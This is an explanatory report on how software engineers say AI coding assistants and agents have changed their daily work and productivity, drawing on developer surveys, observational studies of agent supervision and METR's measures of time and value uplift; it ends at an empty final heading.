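# How software engineers report that AI coding tools have changed their productivity and the value of their work

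## What are AI coding tools, and how far have they entered engineers' work?

AI coding tools are programs that use large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text and code to predict what comes next) to write, explain, test or repair software. Widely used versions have been available since 2021. The early ones finished the line a programmer was typing. By 2026 the newest could take a task described in a sentence or two, work through it alone and return a finished set of changes. Few professions have reorganised around AI so early or so quickly, and engineers have discussed the change extensively in blog posts, interviews and large surveys. Most of this evidence is self-report, meaning what people say about their own work rather than what someone has recorded or measured.

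### From a request to working software

Writing code is one part of a software engineer's job, and often not the longest. Suppose an online shop wants its customers to be able to save a basket and come back to it later. The engineer first has to find out exactly what the shop wants, such as whether the basket should follow a customer from phone to laptop and what should happen if a price changes overnight. Somebody at the shop has to decide, and may not have considered these questions. The engineer then designs the feature, working out where to store the baskets, for how long, and which existing parts of the system need access to them. After that, the engineer writes the code, along with tests, which are small programs that run the new code on known cases and check the results. If a result is wrong, the engineer debugs the code, which means looking for the cause.

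Once the code works on the engineer's own machine, the engineer opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others check before it joins the main code. In code review, a colleague reads the changes, asks for revisions and eventually approves them. The team then releases the code to the live system, which engineers call production, and someone has to maintain it by fixing the faults customers find and keeping it running as everything around it changes. Work can also return to an earlier stage, as when a reviewer's question reopens the design or a fault in production reopens the original request. The time each stage takes varies widely between teams, so a tool that halves the hours spent typing code may matter a great deal to one team and hardly at all to another.

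### Three generations of tools

The first AI coding tools completed lines of code. The tool runs inside the editor, predicts what comes next from the code around the cursor, and shows its prediction in grey. The engineer accepts it with a keystroke or keeps typing. GitHub Copilot made this method familiar. Our World in Data, a publisher of research statistics, starts its chart of AI use among developers at zero in 2020 because no mainstream assistant was available before 2021. With completion, engineers had less to type and didn't have to remember as many function names or the order of their inputs, but they still decided what the code should do.

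Chat assistants followed with ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022, according to *Survey Questions* from DORA, Google's research programme on how teams deliver software. An engineer could now describe a function in plain words and get a draft, or paste in an error message and ask for the cause. Engineers began using chat for many first drafts and for much of what they used to search for on the web, but they still had to copy text between the chat window and the project. Here, "AI coding assistant" means a completion or chat tool that suggests or writes code on request while the engineer stays at the keyboard.

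Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), the yearly questionnaire of the question-and-answer site for programmers, shows that AI use was concentrated in the middle of the development process. Among respondents who used AI, 82% used it to write code, 68% to search for answers and 57% to debug. Only 27% used it for testing, 13% for committing and reviewing code, 12% for planning and 4.5% for deployment and monitoring, the work of releasing software and checking how it runs.

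A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps. Unlike a chat assistant, it works in a loop, searching the project for the relevant files, editing them, running the tests and using the error messages to try again until the tests pass or it stops. The engineer describes the task and checks the result, but the writing, testing and debugging in between can proceed without them. Some agents run on the engineer's own computer and others on a remote server. According to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), coding agents became established around late 2024 and early 2025.

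The newer tools were added to the older ones, and product names don't reliably show which kind a person is using. GitHub Copilot began with completion and now also offers an agent. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 14% of respondents said they used AI only for completion. The survey defined agents as software able to "operate with minimal to no direct human intervention". This strict definition may have led people who check every step to say they didn't use agents.

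Engineers who name a turning point choose the winter of 2025 to 2026 as the time when agents became good enough to trust with whole tasks. Survey figures fit that date. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by JetBrains, which sells programming tools, reports that 18% of developers used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, at work in January 2026, and 39% did by May to July. Codex, OpenAI's agent, rose from 3% to 16%. Over the same months, Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, fell from 18% to 12%. Copilot fell from 29% to 21% over the year. These figures measure uptake, so they are only indirect evidence that agents improved. Better models would increase uptake, but so would employers buying subscriptions in bulk or engineers copying their colleagues.

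### How many engineers use them

The longest run of comparable figures comes from Stack Overflow, which added questions on AI to its survey in 2023. *A look back before we look forward* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that 44% of respondents were using AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The training firm Ardan Labs gives the 2026 figure as 83% in *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026).

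| Year | Respondents using AI tools | What the question covered | Respondents using agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | AI in "your development process" | no figure |
| 2024 | 62% | the same | no figure |
| 2025 | 79% | the same, with answers split by frequency | 31% |
| 2026 | 83% | AI tools or agents "in your role at work", by type of tool | 66% of AI users |

The last step in that series is the least certain, because the survey's wording changed in 2026. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow asked until 2025 whether people used AI in their development process. In 2026 it asked about AI at work in general, and respondents ticked the kinds of tool they used or a box for none. Somebody who writes code by hand and has a chatbot tidy up emails could reasonably have answered no in 2025 and yes in 2026. The definition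 of a professional developer also changed, from people who called themselves developers by profession to people who create code as a primary part of their job. The rise was only four points, so the new wording could account for all of it or hide a larger one.

By then the share using any AI had little room left to grow, so how much people use it is more informative. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents do so daily. Of those who use any AI tool daily, 31% spend four or more hours a day with it, 24% two to four hours and 26% one to two.

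The results page of Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) states that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. This figure almost certainly describes only daily users, because the three bands above add up to 81%. If AI users in general are as likely to be daily users as those with assistants and agents are, then about 60% of all respondents use AI every day, about half use it for an hour or more, and about one in five use it for four hours or more. That is still a large part of the working day for tools that hardly anyone had five years earlier. An hour of use has also become harder to define, because an engineer who starts an agent and goes into a meeting might or might not count that hour.

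Surveys agree that the use of coding agents is rising but disagree about how many engineers use them. Stack Overflow polled 1,100 developers and other working professionals in late April 2026, and 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in the 2025 survey. Daily use rose from 14% to 37%. In the large survey that summer, 66% of AI users worked with coding agents, which is roughly 55% of all respondents if 83% use AI. JetBrains found that 90% of professional developers used agents at least weekly and 68% used them daily. The April poll's wider mix of people, which included students, researchers and executives, does not fully explain the gap, because only 51% of its full-stack developers (engineers who build both the visible part of an application and the systems behind it) used agents weekly or more often. Some of the gap must come from the months between the two surveys, when use was rising fast,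 and some from what each company counted as an agent and whom it reached. It seems safe to say that more than half of engineers were using agents by mid-2026, but a more exact figure depends on the survey.

In the April poll, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 69% of agent users worked with a single agent, against 17% with several specialised ones. AI use also varies by stage of the job. In the 2026 survey, 67% used it to generate code in areas they already knew and 61% for debugging, but only 20% for deploying, running or troubleshooting production systems. Ardan Labs reports 58% for writing or improving tests. The 2024 figures were 27% for testing and 4.5% for deployment, which suggests that AI use is spreading beyond writing code, though the answer options differed between the two years.

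Stack Overflow's 2026 survey had 103 questions and received 30,903 responses from 169 countries. It opened on 23 June (*The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!*, 2026) and ran for seven weeks, and the results appeared on 6 October. Fewer than half the respondents, about 14,400, answered the questions on attitudes to AI and trust in its output. The survey platform blocks access from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Crimea, and some people in China may have had trouble reaching it.

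Anyone can take part, and Stack Overflow advertises the survey mainly on its own site, blog and email list, so the sample is self-selected and frequent visitors are more likely to be in it. That could bias the AI figures downwards, since engineers who now put their questions to an AI have less reason to visit. In the 2026 survey, 64% said they came less often for simple questions. The sample is also shrinking: the response counts that Stack Overflow published imply about 65,000 participants in 2024 and 49,000 in 2025. The answers alone don't show how the people who stopped coming differ from those who stayed.

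### What kinds of evidence there are

Engineers' first-person accounts, in blog posts and talks, give details that questionnaires miss, such as the task, the tool and what went wrong on a particular attempt. Engineers tend to share these accounts after something striking has happened, so the accounts cannot show how common an experience is.

In interviews, researchers can choose whom to ask and press for examples, which brings out reasons and second thoughts. But a few dozen people, however well chosen, are too few to estimate percentages for a whole profession.

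The percentages and trends from surveys reflect what people believe and are willing to report. They are also subject to selection effects, distortions that arise when the people who take part, or the tasks they submit, differ from the rest. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* quotes a warning from the publishers of a survey of 7,258 web developers that people who already use AI and care about it are more likely to answer a questionnaire on the subject. JetBrains tries to correct for such effects by giving more weight to the answers of under-represented groups, based on region, employment, programming language and familiarity with its own products. But JetBrains acknowledges in its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) that its customers may still have been more likely to respond, and weighting cannot correct for differences in enthusiasm that the survey did not measure.

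Records of work, such as pull request counts and release dates, do not depend on anyone's memory or mood. But they cover only work that leaves a trace, and a pull request can contain a week's careful work or a single spelling correction. If the counts rise after a team adopts an agent, the records alone are not enough to separate the agent's effect from that of a new manager, or from the effect of the most enthusiastic people adopting it first.

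A randomised controlled trial deals with that last problem by choosing at random which people or tasks use AI, so that a difference in results larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the AI. Trials are slow, mostly small, and limited to tasks that fit inside an experiment. Engineers have often moved on to other tools by the time a trial is published, and a trial of chat assistants is weak evidence about agents that work for hours by themselves.

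## What do engineers say a working day now consists of?

Engineers who work with coding agents say they spend much of the day describing tasks, waiting for results and checking them, and less of it writing code. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study of how they do this. Between August and October 2025, the researchers watched 13 professional developers use agents for 45 minutes each, on tasks the developers had chosen, and surveyed 99 others. All of them had at least three years of professional experience. This study and a few from 2026 give enough detail to follow a feature, such as the online shop's saved basket, from request to pull request.

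### One task with an agent

The engineer still has to find out what the shop wants, and now writes it into a specification because the agent will guess at anything left out. Eleven of the 13 developers had something to design, and all eleven kept control of the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft by the agent, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. Two of the plans had about 70 steps, but the developers using them never let the agent carry out more than six at once. The median across the group was about two steps per instruction.

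The agent also needs context, the facts about the project that the request doesn't contain. One developer wanted the users of his program to be able to score pieces of annotated text from 1 to 4 by hovering over one and pressing a number key. He told the agent where on the screen the score should appear, which panel to leave alone for now, and which data types and functions to change. He also listed three steps but asked for only the first. A respondent to the survey compared the agent to "a smart kid that knows nothing about you and the outside world". In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 85% picked project goals and requirements as a source of context they trust, and 73% picked code and documentation.

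Then the engineer starts the agent and either watches it or does something else. The length of a run depends on the task. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that developers working on large companies' production software usually handed over only small, well-bounded tasks. One said a typical run took a "few dozen seconds to a minute", which is too short to start anything else. During longer runs, the engineer might write the next specification or start a second agent. Of Huang and colleagues' 99 survey respondents, 31 used several agents, most often to work on separate tasks in parallel.

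Huang and colleagues cite an analysis of livestreamed programming sessions in which people spent over 20% of the stream waiting for the AI. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a framework for describing how developers supervise agents, counts time as waiting only when the developer has left the agent running. If the agent has stopped because it needs an answer, the developer is causing the delay. An engineer with several agents can easily face both kinds of delay at once.

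When the agent finishes, the engineer reads the changes and tries them out. Nine of the 13 observed developers reviewed every change, all in a field they knew well. Three others, working in unfamiliar fields, didn't necessarily read the code. Instead, they watched the agent's decisions and how the finished program behaved, and two of them refused to let the agent install extra software. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the existing system worked.

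An engineer who finds a mistake can tell the agent to correct it or correct it by hand. Five of the nine careful readers sent corrections back to the agent, one of them so that it would have a complete record of the changes. The other four edited the code themselves, and one of them said this saved time in the long run because he would not have to explain everything again later. An engineer who keeps seeing the same mistake can also write a standing rule or a test that applies to every later task, and 18 survey respondents kept such rules.

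Finally, the engineer opens a pull request and is responsible for its contents. One respondent independently checked all of the agent's code, explaining, "I am responsible for all code and deliverables".

Work with coding agents is often interrupted. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use these agents, 37% often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused, 39% reached their usage limit before finishing a task, and 25% lost progress when the agent's context reset unexpectedly.

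### Enthusiasts and people who went back

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, surveyed more than 300 software developers in the winter of 2025 to 2026. He reports in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* that most of them had moved from writing their own code to instructing agents. He gives no percentages, and at least one respondent was a reader of his site, so the survey is better evidence that the change was common than of how common it was.

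The essay is mainly about one of his correspondents, an unnamed senior engineer in Silicon Valley. In January the engineer wrote that he had been an AI sceptic until he tried Claude Code. He had stopped using an ordinary code editor, and guessed that a task that once took a week now took two days. Months later he wrote that features he had built with the agent had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss had told him he would lose his job if it happened again. He has gone back to writing most of his code by hand, and uses AI for tests, throwaway scripts and tasks he finds especially annoying.

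Readers who replied to the essay described both kinds of day. One had told Newport during the survey that he loved building things with Claude Code, when he was mostly working on a project of his own. He then used the agent on his employer's software for reinsurance contracts, a large and messy system, and had to redo most of the work. In the biggest change, the new code handled one case correctly and broke all the others. He still enjoys line completion, and uses agents only for low-risk, repetitive edits.

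Another reader had none of these problems. He had built several products with Claude Code since the start of the year, all still running and a few bringing in revenue. His agents also test the code and fix faults that appear in production, and he has Codex review what Claude has written. He spends his own time deciding what the products should do and arguing with the AI about their architecture. He says he is busier than ever and having a lot of fun.

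These people are anonymous, and a sceptical essay attracts readers who agree with it. Even so, the enthusiast and the developer from the reinsurance company explain their different experiences in the same way. The enthusiast works mainly on greenfield projects, which have no existing code to fit in with. The other developer's agent did well on a greenfield project and badly on an old system. If they are right, two engineers with the same tool and similar skills could honestly give opposite accounts of it, depending on how old their employer's software is.

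### What professionals hand over and what they keep

Huang and colleagues' survey supports this explanation. They asked the 99 respondents which tasks they preferred to do with and without agents, grouped the answers by type of task, and counted how many people described agents as suitable or unsuitable for each type.

| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small, simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
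| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Tedious or repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Writing documentation | 20 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| General refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 18 | 3 |
| Prototypes and small projects | 12 | 0 |
| Debugging in general | 12 | 8 |
| High-level plans and architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Code that needs no changes or checks | 5 | 23 |
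| Fitting in with existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic and specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

An engineer who followed this pattern for the saved basket would have the agent write the storage code, tests and documentation. The engineer would decide what happens when a price changes overnight. This is business logic, a rule particular to the company. They might also connect the basket to the shop's old payment system by hand.

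Respondents disagreed about using agents for design. Of the 36 who mentioned high-level planning, 23 thought agents were unsuitable for it, and one said he never trusted language models with system design. Some of those who did use agents for planning kept control of the design and used the agent to find gaps in their own thinking. One of the observed developers told his agent to challenge what he proposed. No respondent wanted agents to work with complete autonomy.

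An agent can handle a large job when the technology is familiar. One observed developer used an agent to move a project to React, a widely used library for building web pages, in three days. He estimated that the move would have taken two weeks without the agent, and he had not found a bug in the result. Huang and colleagues suspect the agent succeeded because React is so common and the earlier code gave the agent a structure to follow.

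The title of their paper refers to vibe coding, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's name for accepting an AI's code on trust and forgetting that the code exists. The developers they studied did not work this way. On average, survey respondents changed the agent's code about half the time, and 50 of the 99 mentioned setting the architecture themselves. They also rated their enjoyment of developing with agents, compared with developing without them, at an average of 5.1 out of 6.

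The enjoyment score deserves the least weight because Huang and colleagues sought out people interested in AI. They emailed 4,141 GitHub users who had been active around AI projects, and only 6% replied. People who had tried agents and given up would rarely have been in that group. The counts of suitable tasks are less vulnerable to this bias, since enthusiasts have little reason to invent weaknesses, but these counts describe the agents of autumn 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so some tasks in the lower half of the table may now rank higher.

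### From creating to verifying

In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) sent professional engineers who used AI coding assistants a questionnaire in October 2024 and another in April 2025. The first had 158 eligible respondents and the second 101. Ninety-five people answered both, so the study can show how individual engineers' work changed over time. Vella and Blincoe, who work at the University of Auckland, recruited through social media, professional networks and nine organisations that passed on the invitation. About two in five of the first group lived in New Zealand.

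Respondents rated whether they spent more or less time on six tasks when they used an AI assistant, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more), with 3 meaning about the same. The table gives the averages for the 88 people whose answers Vella and Blincoe could compare.

| Task | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 2.10 | 1.92 |
| Refactoring | 2.48 | 2.39 |
| Designing | 2.94 | 2.89 |
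| Testing | 2.52 | 2.77 |
| Debugging | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| Reviewing code | 2.93 | 3.16 |

In the full April group, 82% said they spent less time writing code and 2% said they spent more. No single task changed by a statistically significant amount over the six months. Vella and Blincoe then grouped designing, writing and refactoring as creation, and testing, debugging and reviewing as verification. The gap between the two averages grew from 0.26 to 0.53, a statistically significant change that they call a shift from creation to verification.

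Respondents' average rating for verification in April 2025 was 2.92, still slightly below the midpoint, so on average they did not report spending more time checking than before AI. They had cut their writing time far more than their checking time, which made checking a larger share of the remaining work.

Vella and Blincoe had expected more people to report extra testing and review. They suggest that engineers may not think of reading an AI's suggestion as code review, because they do it while still writing, so the six familiar tasks don't capture it. They propose a new category, supervisory engineering work, which consists of directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. This is broader than code review because it includes directing the AI before there is any code to read. One respondent described the job in April 2025 as "Mostly reading the code and directing AI on the right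 way", and another talked of coaching the AI until it produced something usable.

The idea has precedents outside software. Engineers who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles used the term "supervisory control" for directing and monitoring a machine that acts on its own between commands. Lisanne Bainbridge, whose work on automation Vella and Blincoe cite, described monitoring such a machine as "very boring but very responsible". Vella and Blincoe argue that software engineers' supervision is more active than this, because a factory operator can compare a process with a target, while an engineer has to judge each piece of generated code separately and decide from one prompt to the next how much to hand over.

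The evidence for the supervision category is weaker than the evidence for the fall in writing time. It comes from open-ended answers that Vella, a practising engineer, sorted into themes, and the study did not measure how many hours supervision took. Vella and Blincoe present the category as an idea for others to investigate.

In both questionnaires, 84% of respondents said AI tools had improved their productivity. Between the two, ratings for the speed of feedback rose significantly. Ratings for flow, the ability to concentrate without interruption, fell from 3.54 to 3.36 on a scale where 3 meant that AI made no difference, and ratings for mental load fell from 3.74 to 3.60. One respondent reported less time "in the zone" because they kept switching context while the AI produced code.

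Vella and Blincoe call the combination of steady productivity and a worsening experience a paradox, but the worsening was modest. Neither the fall in concentration ratings nor the one in mental effort ratings was statistically significant, and the average respondent still thought AI helped with both, only less than before. The clearer warning is that 27% of people rated at least one of feedback, flow or mental load as worse with AI than without, up from 14%. Flow was the most common complaint among them.

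The study covered only people who were still using AI, so the 84% leaves out anyone who had tried the tools and stopped. Some of those who dropped out after the first questionnaire may also have been disappointed with the tools. By April, 82% of those who answered both questionnaires were using a different combination of tools, which could account for some of the shift.

Most importantly, the study predates the wide use of coding agents. GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT were the most common tools at both dates. Later writers have applied its findings to agents anyway. For example, *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), a paper on how AI is changing software production, cites the 82% figure as evidence of a shift towards increasingly autonomous development.

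*From Delegation to Action Approval*, published in November 2026, surveyed 203 developers who use agents. Among them, 83% said agents had reduced their workload and 72% said agents reduced the mental effort of their tasks. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents gave both kinds of answer. Both can be true if agents remove the easier work and leave engineers with less but more tiring work. That fits the idea of supervisory engineering work, but the survey doesn't show whether time has moved further towards verification, because the developers were not asked the 2024 questions and answered only once.

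### When engineers trust the output

Stack Overflow (2026) asked respondents how far they trusted the output of AI tools and agents in their work. The largest group, 48%, said they trusted it when they could easily verify it. Another 16% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, 16% for many tasks but not for important decisions, and 7% for many tasks including important decisions, while 12% did not trust it for most of their work.

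Stack Overflow reports that 87% had some trust in AI output in 2026, compared with 31% in 2025. Trust may well have grown, but the comparison exaggerates the rise. The 87% counts everyone except the last group and the few who were unsure, so it includes people who would rely on AI only for low-risk tasks or only after checking. Many of these people could have said in 2025 that they distrusted its accuracy.

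Ease of checking helps explain which tasks engineers hand over to AI tools. An engineer can check in a minute that a saved basket appears on both a phone and a laptop. But they may have to read a lot of code to check that a rule about overnight price changes doesn't conflict with a discount elsewhere in the system, so writing the rule by hand would take little more work.

People who use AI more also trust it more. In Stack Overflow's 2025 figures, which the company discusses in *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. Experience with the tools could build trust, or people who distrust them could use them less. Over six months, one of Vella and Blincoe's respondents became less cautious and checked fewer facts, while another spent more time asking whether the code was correct, secure and maintainable. The share of respondents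 who ranked maintainability as their main concern rose from 3% to 19%, and no other concern changed significantly.

Most engineers who use agents say they keep them under close control. In Stack Overflow's April 2026 poll, most people rarely or never let agents run on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval. Among the minority who ran several specialised agents, 85% used agents every day, compared with 54% of those who ran a single agent.

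Engineers have reason to overstate how carefully they check code, since careful checking is part of the job and few would admit in a survey that they skip it. Huang and colleagues saw nine developers review every change, but the developers knew researchers were watching. Newport's senior engineer was more candid. He said that code from an agent looks reasonable but can hide serious faults, and that reviewing it properly is so hard that it becomes "easy to just blow it off" when everyone is trying to work faster.

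Even a thorough review may not give an engineer the understanding that comes from writing the code. Another of Newport's readers, who had recently moved from management back to engineering, used an agent to fix a difficult bug in an unfamiliar part of the project. The agent produced a fix immediately, and he spent several days reviewing it before submitting it. His colleagues, who are strict about that part of the system, approved it with little trouble. A week later he could barely explain the fix to his manager, and he has decided to go back to writing code by hand.

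## What is the difference between working faster and producing more value?

Most engineers who use AI say it has made them more productive, but how much more is harder to say because the question has several correct answers. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) shows why with an example from Cunningham's work at METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Suppose he spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours without it. He then seems to do 16 hours' work in an eight-hour day, doubling his productivity. But he says he wouldn't otherwise spend his time on such work, so his real gain is much smaller.

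Engineers have the same difficulty whenever AI changes which tasks they take on as well as how fast they finish them. Shifting time towards tasks that take less time with AI is called task substitution, and any measure of productivity has to account for it.

### Three measures of uplift

*Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) addresses the difference between working faster and producing more value by defining uplift in three ways. Old tasks are what a person would do in a typical day without AI, such as a working day in 2021. New tasks are what the same person chooses to do once AI is available, including anything they still do by hand.

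- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the time the new tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift in value is the value of everything the person produces with AI, divided by the value of what they would produce without it, when they are free to choose different tasks in each case.

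The two measures based on time are both kinds of speed uplift. Under some simplifying assumptions, value uplift always falls between them:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Value can be anything a person is trying to maximize, such as profit or the number of papers a researcher finishes. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) also covers the case where someone can rank results but can't put a number on them. Value uplift then depends on how much longer the person would need without AI to produce something equally valuable.

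### A working day with and without AI

METR describes a software engineer who has eight hours a day for writing documents and pull requests. Without AI, each takes an hour, and the engineer writes four of each. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so they now write four documents and eight pull requests.

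The old tasks, four documents and four pull requests, took eight hours. With AI, the documents still take four hours but the pull requests take only two, for a total of six. Eight divided by six is 1.33, an uplift of 33%.

The new tasks are four documents and eight pull requests. They take 8 hours with AI and would take 12 without it, an uplift of 50% (12 / 8 = 1.5).

Measuring value uplift requires a rule for what the work is worth. METR uses value = √(documents × pull requests). Under this rule, doubling both doubles the value, and a day with no documents is worth nothing, however many pull requests it contains. If the product of documents and pull requests in a day rises from 16 to 32, the day's value rises from 4 to about 5.66, an uplift of 41%.

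The rule also explains why the engineer still divides the day equally. Moving an hour to documents would give five documents and six pull requests, and moving an hour to pull requests would give three documents and ten pull requests. Either combination is worth only 5.48.

With the same numbers, value uplift lies between the other two because the engineer can change the mix of work. Repeating the old day exactly with AI would take six hours, but the engineer could produce the same value in about 5.7 hours by writing fewer documents and more pull requests, so the six-hour figure understates the gain. Repeating the new day exactly without AI would take 12 hours, but the engineer could produce the same value in about 11.3 hours by writing more documents and fewer pull requests, so the 12-hour figure overstates the gain.

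### Why the gap widens

In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes an hour either way. The rule for value is the same. The engineer again spends half of each day on pull requests and half on documents. Without AI, half a day is enough for four-fifths of a pull request.

| | Pull request falls from 1 hour to ½ | Pull request falls from 5 hours to 1 |
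|---|---|---|
| Day without AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| Day with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Uplift on old tasks | 8 ÷ 6 hours = +33% | 8 ÷ 4.8 hours = +67% |
| Uplift in value | √32 ÷ √16 = +41% | √16 ÷ √3.2 = +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 12 ÷ 8 hours = +50% | 24 ÷ 8 hours = +200% |

The engineer in the second example could truthfully claim to be 1.7, 2.2 or 3 times as productive.

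The gap widens because the old day contained few pull requests and the new day contains many. Even if pull requests took no time at all, the old day's documents would still take four hours, so uplift on old tasks could never exceed 2x. Uplift on new tasks has no such limit, because engineers write more pull requests as they get faster, and each one is counted as the five hours it would once have taken. Under METR's assumptions, if pull requests become n times faster, the uplift is 2n/(n + 1) on old tasks, √n in value and (n + 1)/2 on new tasks. At 20 times faster, that is 1.9x, 4.5x and 10.5x.

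Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, applies the square-root formula to Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers there used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, eight times the code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. This assumes that a line of AI code is worth as much as a line of older code. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought that AI code might be 1.5 times as long for the same function and that much of it might have very little value, leaving about 2.5 times as much useful code. The formula would then give a productivity gain of only 1.6x. Kwa thinks the true gain is probably about 2.5x.

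The square root is an assumption about how easily one kind of work can replace another. Cunningham calculates the gain when AI makes work that used to take a tenth of someone's time five times faster. If the person needs all their kinds of work in fixed proportions, output rises by 8.7%. If they can easily replace one kind with another, it rises by 40%. If the work takes a tenth of their time now, the gain is 40% for fixed proportions and 8.7% for easily replaced work, because people who can easily switch moved much of that time there only after AI made the work faster. Engineers who know how much faster AI has made a task and how long they spend on it today still can't calculate the increase in value without knowing how they divided their time before AI.

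### The same problem in the cost of living

The ordering of the three measures comes from the theory of price indices, which deals with how much better or worse off people are when prices change and shoppers change what they buy. The Russian economist Konüs published the central idea in 1924. Diewert (2021) explains in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* that Konüs defined the true change in the cost of living as the change in the least a household must spend to stay equally well off. Statisticians can't observe that amount, but they can calculate what last year's purchases, or this year's, would cost at each year's prices. If preferences scale in proportion, so that twice as much of everything is exactly twice as good, the true change lies between the two results.

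In METR's version, the price of a task is the time it takes, and the engineer's income is the working day. With AI, the old day's tasks take 75% of the time they used to, and the new day's tasks take 67% of the time they would have taken without AI. The true figure under METR's square-root rule is 71%. Diewert adds that when the two observable figures are close, their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is a good approximation to the true one. Under METR's rule it is exact, since 3/4 × 2/3 is 1/2, and the square root of 1/2 is about 0.71.

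When prices fall a lot, the two figures can be too far apart to be useful. Cunningham imagines a technology that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Households used to spend almost nothing on gold, so the cost of their old shopping hardly changes. If they now spend 1% of their income on things made of gold, their new shopping would have cost about twice their income at the old gold price, a figure that greatly overstates how much richer they have become.

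### Cadillac tasks

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that a person takes on only because AI has made it quick to do, and that adds much less value than the time saved suggests. The name comes from Cunningham, who compares AI to a change that makes a Cadillac, an American luxury car, cost the same as a Toyota. Buyers who switch to the Cadillac are better off, but by less than the old difference in price, because they had never been willing to pay that difference.

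Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them started building personal apps with Claude Code once its model could produce a working app in a single attempt. Such an app might once have taken him months and now takes minutes. He had built almost none before, which they take as evidence that the apps weren't worth much compared with the effort. That evidence leaves a wide range of possible values. If an app would take 100 hours by hand and takes one with AI, his not building it before shows that it was worth less than 100 hours of his other work, and his building it now suggests that it is worth at least one. Measured as uplift on new tasks, the app counts as the full 100 hours.

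The engineering examples are mostly tools that engineers build for themselves. Kwa lists several that METR staff would not have written by hand, including a program that maps how a project's tasks depend on each other and a web page for following agents during long runs. In another case, someone reworked a project's entire statistical method for a single check. METR (2026), reporting on a survey of technical workers, shows how much one such task can distort a survey answer. If someone spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and AI doesn't speed up the rest of their work, their speed uplift for the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x, even if the website is of little use.

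Tasks that engineers would not have done without AI seem to be common. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025, and they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation and experiments that were not worth trying by hand. The respondents work for the company that sells the tool, and they were guessing at what they would otherwise have done. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) also gives a figure, though it comes from only one person's work. Of eight pull requests, 3.5 were work that the person would not have done without AI, and they made up about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken by hand.

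Some of the new work may be valuable. Anthropic found that 8.6% of Claude Code tasks fixed "papercuts", small annoyances such as badly structured code that engineers normally leave alone, and suggests that these fixes could add up. Willison, in *Writing code is cheap now*, points out that engineers learned to judge features by whether they justified expensive coding time. Conffab's *Writing code is cheap now* (2026) quotes his advice to send the prompt to an agent even when instinct says the task isn't worth the time, since at worst the engineer finds out ten minutes later that it wasn't worth the cost of running the agent. This could well be a good bet if the result is easy to check. An engineer who follows the advice will also take on many Cadillac tasks, and will look far more productive on any measure based on new tasks.

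Most records of work can support only that kind of measure, because they show what people did with AI but not what they would have done without it. Epoch AI, a research group, had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, for each pull request merged into the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Among 41 core contributors, 8% of the days on which someone contributed in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of such work, up from 2% a year earlier. The models agreed well on which pull requests were larger but less well on the hours, and for a typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI says that even perfect estimates would give only an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. The same limit applies to METR's analysis of transcripts from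 seven staff members' Claude Code sessions in January 2026, in which METR found that AI made the tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster.

### When the ordering fails

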